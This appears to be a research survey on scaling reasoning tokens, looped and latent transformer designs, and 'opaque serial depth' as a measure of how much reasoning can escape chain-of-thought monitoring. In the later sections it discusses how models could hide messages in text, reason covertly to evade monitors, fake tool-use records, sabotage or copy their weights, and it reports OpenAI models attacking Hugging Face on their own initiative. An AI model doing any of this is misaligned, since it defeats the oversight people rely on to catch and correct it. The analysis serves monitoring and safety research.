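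Results from repeated attempts fit this. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI agents, collects several in a review of scoring methods. AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, solved almost 0% of problems with one try, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept growing as the number of attempts increased by four orders of magnitude. Where no automatic checker existed, though, choosing among the attempts by majority vote or with a learned scorer stopped improving results after several hundred attempts.

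McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by letting models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the models were told after each answer whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when they weren't. Without feedback, 98% of the runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer and 2% because it ran out of tokens, so a larger token budget would have done little for most runs.

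### Text that no longer fits in the context

A model can attend only to text within its context window. When the window fills up, the software usually replaces older text with a summary. This step, called compaction, may drop a detail that matters later. Ord points out that most published curves stop before this happens, and guesses that returns fall somewhat beyond about a million tokens.

Experiments by McFadyen and colleagues suggest the drop need not be severe. Their setup compacted the text whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, yet scores on several benchmarks were still rising at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. But those budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so the amount of new reasoning is much smaller than the totals.

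Newer models also handle long texts better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8% on a test of finding the right passages among many similar ones in 512,000 to a million tokens. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can also keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows. The amount of computation required remains an obstacle. With plain attention, the 100-billion-parameter model from the start of this section would use about 14 times as much computation on attention as on everything else by the millionth token. This is one reason developers use forms of attention that need less computation.

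### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Inverse scaling means a model does worse as it gets more of some resource, in this case reasoning tokens. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) describes tasks that show this effect. Some were easy counting questions with irrelevant numbers added. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more the irrelevant material distracted them. OpenAI's models resisted the distraction better but tended to mistake a problem for a familiar one that it resembled.

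Models can also reason their way from a good answer to a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last submission instead of its best one, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models repair real software and can run it, scores didn't fall, and models kept a correct solution once they had one.

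A correlation between long chains and wrong answers is weak evidence of inverse scaling, because models write more on hard questions and also get them wrong more often. To show the effect, researchers have to vary the length of reasoning on the same questions, as Gema and colleagues did. Their tasks were designed to bring out the effect, so their results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

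### Training on long reasoning

Developers can use long reasoning to train a model that then needs less of it. The procedure is known as distillation when a model learns to imitate the output of another, usually larger one, and it can run in a loop:

1. A model works on many problems with a large token budget.
2. A checker keeps the chains that reach a correct answer.
3. The developer trains a model on those chains, or on shortened versions of them.
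4. The new model solves similar problems with fewer tokens, and gets a large budget for harder ones.

AlphaZero already worked this way. Its search found better moves than the network did alone, the network learned to suggest those moves directly, and the next search started from the stronger network.

Training a model on shortened versions of its own reasoning can quickly save more compute than it uses. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes a million chains of 20,000 tokens, which takes 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training it on versions shortened to 2,000 tokens takes another 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the model can then answer in 2,000 tokens what used to take 20,000, each answer saves 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the total savings exceed the compute used after about 1.4 million answers.

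Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year, and names distillation as one of several causes, along with better hardware and more concise reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running one set of benchmarks fell much faster, by a median of 73-fold per year, though the estimate varies hugely with the method. Neither figure isolates the effect of distillation. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for the loop are in place but that outsiders can't observe whether companies are running it.

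The loop works best where a checker exists, and a checker that tests only final answers will accept reasoning chains that reached the right answer by luck. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Training also can't remove steps that a computation must perform in sequence, though the model may learn a shortcut for the cases it usually gets.

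### Which tasks reward longer reasoning?

Larger budgets help far more on some tasks than on others. The table gives the average gains McFadyen and colleagues measured when they exceeded the budgets evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Increase in token budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | hard mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
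| TerminalBench | work on a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | repairing software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the starting point was high. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The clearest negative result is HealthBench, where a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference.

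A smaller model using a lot of inference compute can substitute for a larger one on work that a computer can check, such as formal proofs and programs with good tests, as long as it sometimes finds a correct solution. For mathematics without such a checker, longer reasoning can probably make up for about a tenfold difference in training compute.

A larger model may gain more from each extra token than a smaller one on long or difficult technical projects, so more reasoning may widen the gap between them. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with about a ninth of the compute. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. The smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests conversations with customers, possibly because the tasks were easy enough for the smaller model.

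A larger model or a search tool helps more with factual questions than longer reasoning does. Extra reasoning soon stops helping with advice and other work where the model gets no sign of whether it is right, and a user may do better to keep the first good answer.

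## Does the extra computation have to be written in words?

No, a model can also carry intermediate results from step to step in its internal vectors. Researchers call this latent reasoning. Some designs run the same layers several times before producing each token, and others feed the vector from the top layer back into the bottom one. In theory, looping takes far fewer steps than a chain of thought on problems that a fast parallel algorithm can solve, but the larger published looped models run their layers only two to four times.

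### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. It produces a token as follows.

1. Two layers turn the text into vectors.
2. A block of four layers receives these vectors together with a random starting state, and outputs a new state.
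3. The block runs again on the new state and the same text vectors, as many times as the user chooses.
4. Two final layers turn the last state into a probability for every token.

With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence. The block needs the text vectors in every loop for the same reason that an algorithm that gradually improves an estimate needs the data at every step.

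During training, the number of loops varied at random around a mean of 32 so the model would work with different numbers of loops. To save memory, the training procedure worked back through only the last eight loops when computing updates to the model's weights. Performance kept improving up to a higher number of loops on GSM8K than on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that require less reasoning.

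A result from the top of the block returns to the bottom in the next loop without passing through a token. But if each loop has its own cache, information still can't move from a later step at one token to an earlier step at the next. The fifth loop at the newest position can use only what earlier positions computed by the same point in their fifth loop. Looping therefore raises the limit on sequential steps per token but doesn't remove it.

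In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looped the entire stack of layers four times. They trained their Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. After each loop, a small "exit gate" estimates the probability that the model should stop. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability of stopping is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model would stop after two loops.

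Such a gate tends to drift towards always using every loop. Later loops usually predict better at first, so the gate assigns them more probability, which gives them more training and makes them better still. Zhu and colleagues prevented this by rewarding the gate during training for spreading its probabilities across the loops.

The two Ouro models matched standard models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not let them store more facts, but the looped models were much better at combining the facts they had.

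This comparison matches models by parameter count rather than computation. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that four loops require about four times as much computation per training token. They argue that the larger Ouro model should be compared with a standard model of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion.

Gao and colleagues' own model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion per token. It runs each layer twice in a row (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3) instead of running the whole stack twice (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3). They compared it with a 30-billion-parameter standard model that took the same time to train. Loopie was behind at first but overtook the standard model after about 600 billion tokens.

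Although training time was equal, Loopie's layers did about 42% more arithmetic by Gao and colleagues' rough measure. Storing fewer layers freed memory for larger batches on each chip, which used the hardware more efficiently. The result therefore shows that looping can be worthwhile on current hardware, but not that it achieves more per FLOP.

### Feeding a vector back instead of a token

In an ordinary transformer, only the sampled token returns to the bottom layer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which lets the model switch between a language mode and a latent mode. In latent mode, the top layer's vector becomes the next input instead of a sampled token. Each of these continuous thoughts adds a full run through the layers, as a written token does, but can carry far more than a token's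 17 bits.

The model learns this in stages, starting with problems that include written reasoning steps. Each later stage replaces one written step with one or more continuous thoughts. Training rewards the model for predicting the remaining text correctly, so the continuous thoughts don't have to encode the sentences they replaced. Training is slow because the continuous thoughts must be computed one after another.

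The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the written token and adds the vector to it. The next input is

(*W*ᴴ *h*) ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳ *e*),

where *h* is the top-layer vector from the previous position and *e* is the embedding of the token just sampled. *W*ᴴ and *W*ᴳ are learned matrices, σ turns every number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each entry gets through. If an entry of *W*ᴴ *h* is 3 and the token's value for it is 0.5, the bottom layer receives 1.5. The formula adds less than 1% to the cost of producing a token.

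Training on this formula directly would be slow, since every position would have to wait for the previous one. Wang and colleagues approximate it with several parallel passes over the same text:

1. The first pass is an ordinary one and produces a top-layer vector at every position.
2. The training software shifts these vectors one position to the right, combines them with the tokens there, and runs all positions through the layers again.
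3. A third pass does the same with the vectors from the second.

Most runs used only ordinary passes for the first 75% of training. A model that then trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes in 3% of the batches fixed this, and the model then remained stable over 1,000 passes.

The models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues report that the models matched or approached the performance of standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. The table gives percentage scores after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. MBPP is a programming test like HumanEval, and each model had three attempts on both.

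| Benchmark | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | The same, reading the prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 50.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 42.3 |

With the extra passes, training this version took as much computation as training on 600 billion ordinary tokens, so part of its lead over the first column comes from extra computation. Its results against the trillion-token model are more impressive, but that model trained with batches four times as large and so received fewer updates than the 400-billion-token models, which may have held it back.

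Feedback also often shortened the written reasoning. Before instruction tuning, a 200-billion-token model wrote shorter solutions on MATH-500 with feedback than without it. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that examples written by ordinary models teach the model to spell everything out again.

Feedback opens a path that never has to pass through a word. This path is as long as the total serial depth of generation, which feedback does not increase. The models don't seem to use it much. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the internal state of four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, with three parallel passes, the most likely next token was the same as before at 99.88% of positions. Three passes can chain the feedback only twice, so very little in these solutions could have depended on a long unwritten chain.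 Larger models, or models trained with reinforcement learning to solve hard problems this way, might use the path more.

### Shared caches and text diffusion

Each loop normally stores its own keys and values, so a model that runs four layers 32 times needs as much cache as an ordinary model with 128 layers. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes this as a serious obstacle on devices with little memory, on top of the waiting time each loop adds. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues say their design can let several loops share the same place in the cache.

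When loops share cache space, a later loop's result can reach an earlier loop at the next token. Suppose a model runs eight loops per token but has cache space for four, so loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored. When the model processes the next token, its first loop reads what loop 5 computed for the previous one. The model can build on this for four more loops, then pass the result to the first loop of the following token. Over 1,000 tokens, this can form a chain of about 4,000 loops, even if the tokens are filler.

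A limit of eight loops per token would then no longer limit how much reasoning can happen without words. Not every shared cache creates this path, and a model may not learn to use it. Sharing can also reduce quality. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its layers twice, performed worse with a shared cache, according to its developers.

Text diffusion models start with a passage of blanks or noise and improve many positions at once over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Their serial depth grows with the number of rounds instead of the number of tokens. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens in 50 rounds runs up to 5,000 layer steps in sequence, compared with 100,000 when it writes one token at a time. How much of the reasoning people can read depends on whether the model passes words or vectors from round to round.

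Diffusion models can also loop their layers within each round. *dLoop* (2026) trained such a model with zero to three extra loops. When the model ran with four or five, its accuracy on GSM8K stayed close to the level with three, at about 78%.

### Loops against chains of thought in theory

A chain of thought needs about one token for each operation in a computation, whereas a looped transformer needs only about one loop for each step of the computation's depth (the number of steps that must happen in sequence), because each loop can update every position at once. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions in three rounds, so it needs seven tokens or three loops.

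Xu and Sato proved a formal version of this observation in *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) and extended it to continuous thought in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025). Their theorem concerns the classes TCᵏ, which are like TC0 except that circuit depth may grow with (log *n*)ᵏ. A looped transformer with about (log *n*)ᵏ loops can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while a chain of thought with (log *n*)ᵏ tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, which most theorists believe is a smaller class.

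The second half of the theorem builds on the result that a chain of log *n* tokens adds nothing to TC0. A chain of (log *n*)ᵏ tokens consists of (log *n*)ᵏ⁻¹ blocks of log *n* tokens each. A constant-depth circuit can compute each block, and connecting these circuits end to end gives a circuit of depth (log *n*)ᵏ⁻¹. The two methods probably differ on solving systems of linear equations. About (log *n*)² loops are enough, but under the usual conjectures a chain of that many tokens is not.

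The theorem counts loops and tokens as equal steps, although a loop recomputes every position and a new token requires computing only one. Xu and Sato argue that this is fair because parallel hardware takes about as long for either. The looped model also needs vectors large enough to hold all the parallel results, so its size may have to grow with the problem.

They then trained small models on four tasks that can be solved by fast parallel methods. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent. Edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one string into another.

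| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 permutations | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Finding out whether two points of a graph are connected | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

On permutations, the looped model already had perfect accuracy with six loops, the number of rounds needed to merge 64 items in pairs. But on connectivity and edit distance, the longest chain of thought was more accurate than eight loops, so needing fewer steps didn't always mean better final accuracy.

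Chains of thought have an advantage of their own, which comes from randomness. The model samples each token, so it can use a chain to carry out a randomised algorithm. A loop applies a fixed rule to its vectors and gives the same result every time. (Huginn's random starting state is no exception, because the design aims for the same final state wherever the loop starts.)

One example is estimating how many settings of a list of switches satisfy at least one of several conditions. A well-known method draws settings at random and extrapolates from how many succeed. No known deterministic method has the same guarantee. Xu and Sato prove that, if randomised methods are more powerful than deterministic ones here, a chain of thought of polynomial length can give accurate estimates for some problems of this kind and a looped model can't.

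That assumption is less well supported than TC0 ≠ NC1, because many complexity theorists expect that deterministic algorithms can replace randomized ones with at most a polynomial slowdown, and a strong form of that conjecture would make the assumption false. The advantage may still matter in practice, since randomized methods are often much simpler. Xu and Sato's models with a chain of thought also came closer to sampling evenly from all valid colorings of a graph, while the looped models kept returning to a small subset.

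A model can loop its layers and also write a chain of thought, as versions of both Ouro and Loopie do.

### How many loops work in practice?

Training becomes less stable as the number of loops grows. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) ran the same six layers 6, 9 or 12 times. Training error was higher with nine loops than with six for most of the period studied. According to the paper, the instability may arise because corrections from all the loops pile up in the shared layers, and because the vectors grow too large as each loop adds to them. A modified design trained stably with 12 loops.

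Other small experiments have gone further. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped four layers up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the total depth. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a ten-layer model reached an effective depth of 60, although some training runs failed beyond recovery. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) tried two, four and eight loops on models with 70 to 300 million parameters. The only runs it excluded as unstable used eight loops on the largest model.

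Whether a finished model benefits from more loops than it had in training varies widely:

- *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, notes that Huginn could make use of 64 loops. Its training had occasionally included such high numbers.
- A small model in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) trained with three loops on paths of four points. It solved paths of 16 points perfectly with six loops, but failed with fewer or more.
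- On binary addition, some of the looped models in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) handled numbers far longer than those in training. Others, trained the same way, failed soon after the training length.
- *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that the performance of one large looped transformer levelled off beyond the loop count it had seen in training.
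- *From Growing to Looping* found that even a model that never looped in training can benefit. If developers had built it by gradually duplicating its middle layers, looping those layers at test time doubled accuracy on certain reasoning tasks.

Larger models have used fewer loops, mainly because of the cost of training.

| Model | Parameters | Loops in training |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 on average |
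| Ouro (2025) | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Loopie (2026) | 6 and 20 billion | 2 |

If accuracy rises with the logarithm of depth, going from two loops to four improves accuracy about as much as going from one to two, but takes twice as much extra computation. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can often get more from it by adding parameters or data. Gao and colleagues found that looping compared best with adding new layers at two loops, and compared less well at higher loop counts. They add that more loops may make sense where computation at inference time is cheap. No published experiment has tested large loop counts on a model as large as those that leading companies sell.

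### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, days before GPT-6 Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth, another name for looped layers. According to the Astra post, the publication compared the approach to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought readable.

In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, Kahn (2026) describes the alarm that followed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless". He noted that when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways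 to find out what had happened.

A looped model can still write a chain of thought between its prompt and its answer. Part of the alarm rested on a misunderstanding of this, as when Kahn writes that the final answer is the model's only readable output. Looping also mostly saves parameters, not the 50% to 90% of computing power that Kahn cites, because each pass through the looped layers takes about as much arithmetic as the same number of ordinary layers.

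Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, Astra included, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He thought this monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

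Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this was compatible with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether a little more training would let Astra use many more loops, and whether the design made it natural to build much deeper models next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, worried that other companies would go further even if OpenAI didn't.

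Others replied that depth matters more than how a model achieves it. Running 32 layers twice gives the same 64 steps per token as running 64 different layers once, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that neither is inherently harder to monitor. The looped version might be slightly easier to monitor because both passes use the same parameters. The post's guess is that Astra uses three or four loops.

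The reply is convincing for a model with a fixed number of loops, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt. A developer has to add and train new layers to double the depth of an ordinary model, but may only need to change one setting to double the depth of a looped one. The experiments above suggest that this works reliably only if training already included high loop counts, as Huginn's did. The risk depends on how OpenAI trained Astra, which Pachocki's statement did not cover.

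The statement also didn't confirm that Astra loops its layers, since a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would fit it equally well. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 doesn't give that model's number of layers, so outsiders can't convert the factor of two into a number of layers. Pachocki didn't say whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole text. These depths could differ enormously if the loops share a cache. He said OpenAI would publish more details later.

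## How much sequential work can a model's architecture hide?

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of sequential computation that passes through no step a person could read. An ordinary language model can hide at most one forward pass of sequential work at a time, because each pass ends in a written token. In today's open models, one pass is at most about 17,000 elementary steps in sequence. A model that feeds its internal vectors back to the bottom layer could hide almost all of its sequential work.

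### Why hard tasks force reasoning into view

The idea behind the measure comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They argue that if a task needs enough steps in sequence, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can then read part of its reasoning. For this to catch dangerous behaviour, four things have to be true:

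- Results from later layers can return to earlier layers only through written tokens.
- The task takes more sequential steps than one forward pass provides.
- The model uses words in its chain of thought much as people do, a habit it acquires by learning to predict human text.
- The harms that overseers worry about most require tasks of this kind.

The premise about layers holds for the standard transformer but fails for some of the looped and latent designs in the previous section. The premise about words is only a tendency, which training can weaken. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models drifted away from readable English when training rewarded only their results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a transformer can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no one can detect them, and they expect fine-tuning could eventually teach a model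 to do this.

Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms probably require long reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying its parameters to another computer. But they call this an open question, since a model trusted with high-stakes work may be able to do damage without much thought. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also lowers its estimate of how much hidden reasoning a model needs to escape oversight, because of the July attack on Hugging Face. The model may only need to work out in its head how to fake the record of its tool use, rather than a complete plan, because it could then do the rest of its thinking unobserved.

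Even if all four premises hold, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. The model could do the incriminating part within single forward passes and write out only reasoning that looks harmless.

Models also often think out loud when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues call this propensity, as opposed to necessity, and say it is unclear how much of the misbehaviour that monitors have caught so far was visible because of each. The distinction matters because a propensity can disappear, for example if a model learns that someone is reading its chain of thought, or if training penalises long chains. Necessity lasts as long as the architecture does, so it is the part that measuring depth can help us assess.

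### Counting the steps between readable points

Counting layers would be the simplest way to measure depth, but it isn't clear what should count as a layer in an unfamiliar design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count steps in a circuit instead. They allow two kinds of gate, each of which adds one step:

- an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, applied to two numbers
- a function of one number that is smooth except at certain break points, such as setting negative values to zero.

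The depth of a network is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, counting only circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this size limit, a huge look-up table could replace the network, and even a very serial computation would count as shallow.

To measure opaque depth rather than depth, one marks some points in the computation as readable, then counts back through the circuit from each readable point until reaching another. The longest such stretch is the opaque serial depth. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the longest stretch is the single pass that produces the last token.

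Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero. This takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies the four incoming numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps), and sets negative results to zero (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
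3. The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps). This takes 3 steps.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, but this is only an upper bound. With one input, the whole network computes a piecewise linear function of a single number, and the rules allow any such function as a single gate, so its true depth is 1. Real models have far too many inputs to reduce to a single gate this way, but nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for one of them, so all published figures are upper bounds.

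For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, the same kind of counting gives

11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T*,

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. Only ten of the layers attend to the whole text, and each of them adds up *T* numbers twice, which explains the factor of 20. At the full context of 128,000 tokens, the logarithm rounds up to 17 and the total is 11,662. At 1,000 tokens it is 11,522, so a text 128 times as long adds only 140 steps.

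Calculating a bound like this by hand takes hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does it in seconds. Its bounds for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones. They ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (in this case, 11 billion of 91 billion), and got a depth of 4,096. The depth for Gemma 3 12B, which uses all its parameters for every token, was 11,268.

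They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but the comparison is weak. Their mixture-of-experts example had 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48, and they measured it at 512 tokens instead of 128,000. Later figures from the same program suggest the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a serial depth of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-parameter version.

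### How opaque depth grows in other designs

Changing the architecture can have a much larger effect. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the length of the vectors. The growth rates come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The last column applies them to 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, leaving out the logarithms.

| Design | Opaque depth grows in proportion to | Example |
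|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 100 |
| Recurrent network, which passes a vector from each token to the next within a layer | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 10,100 |
| Latent chain of thought with *T* unwritten steps | *L* × *T* (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,000,000 |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | no limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | no limit |

In a recurrent network, an unreadable path can move up a layer or along to the next token, but it can't move back down. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, it can therefore make at most 100 moves up and 10,000 along. In a latent chain of thought, the path returns to the bottom after every pass and climbs all 100 layers again. With an unreadable memory, the path has no length limit, because the model can fetch a stored vector, work on it, put it back, and continue in another conversation weeks later. Memories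 stored as readable text don't lengthen the unreadable path.

The row for recurrent networks overstates the serial depth of some of them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that Mamba, a recurrent design, has an equivalent parallel form whose depth exceeds a transformer's by only a logarithmic factor. The software may process the tokens one at a time, but the computation doesn't require it, much as a list of permutations doesn't have to be composed one at a time.

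### Redwood's rule for what counts as readable

The result of any such count depends on which points the user marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people or other models can answer questions about the reasoning from what appears at that point. The other is to look at what training optimised the point to do. In September 2026, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the second idea into a specific standard for Redwood Research, which they call NLS depth. A point counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

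- Before any other training, the model learned to produce human-understandable material there. Text, code, images and sound all qualify, and so does the text of other models that meet the standard.
- Virtually every token that can appear there got its meaning from that early training. This rules out invented tokens, blends of several tokens, and internal vectors.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, such as a code for its internal vectors.
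- Training never sends corrections backwards through the point from later steps. In an ordinary model, the sampling of a token blocks them.

Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates. One of their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the results and setting a negative sum to zero takes one step by their count and three by DeepMind's. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a context of *S* tokens, they get approximately

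NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 27B, with vectors of 5,376 numbers, this is 62 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,332, less than half of DeepMind's 11,662. A careful count for Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model in the same family, shows a similar gap: Redwood Research gets 1,954 where DeepMind has 4,490. Figures from the two methods should therefore never appear in the same comparison.

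Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with a written chain of thought whose NLS depth exceeds 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the parameters active per token. Redwood Research expects depth to grow by about 22% per year, doubling every three to four years, if training compute keeps growing fivefold per year. A latent model that takes 1,000 unwritten steps would multiply its depth by 1,000 at once.

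NLS depth does not depend on whether anyone can understand the text. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, its NLS depth stays the same, because the tokens still meet the conditions. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately left legibility out because no one can predict it before training, and they wanted a company to be able to calculate the number then, when it can still choose another design.

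Redwood Research also worries that a legibility requirement could lead companies to train the chain of thought to look like clean English. The model might then write tidy text that no longer reflects how it reaches its answers. But because NLS depth leaves legibility out, a low value doesn't show that people can follow a model's reasoning, and someone still has to test that on the finished model. One test is to reword the chain of thought while keeping its meaning. If the model then does much worse, it may have been relying on something in the text that human readers don't see, although unfamiliar wording can also lower its performance.

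A shallow model may also learn dangerous skills from a deep one. Sheffield and colleagues mention the risk that a model trained on the output of a latent reasoner could learn to hide messages in its text, a skill it might never have developed on its own. They want companies to disclose when they train models on such output.

### One model with two depths

The amount of sequential work an architecture hides can differ by more than a factor of ten depending on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind built from Gemma 4, drafts a block of tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current draft and, for each position, an average of the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

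Engels and colleagues computed its opaque depth under two assumptions about this hand-over.

| Model and assumption | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, which writes one token at a time | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between rounds | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The last row assumes the model runs all 48 rounds, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it roughly seven to ten times as deep as Gemma 4.

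To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, Engels and colleagues restricted the vectors so that they kept specific information only about tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it didn't need the rest of the information for them. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of these tokens matched the final token at that position or a nearby one, or had a similar meaning. Monitors could also infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's written responses as from Gemma 4's. This may be partly because the long responses in that test consisted of many blocks, which the model writes one after another.

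People would have to keep the drafts to benefit from being able to read them. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who saw only the finished text would miss a step that the answer depended on.

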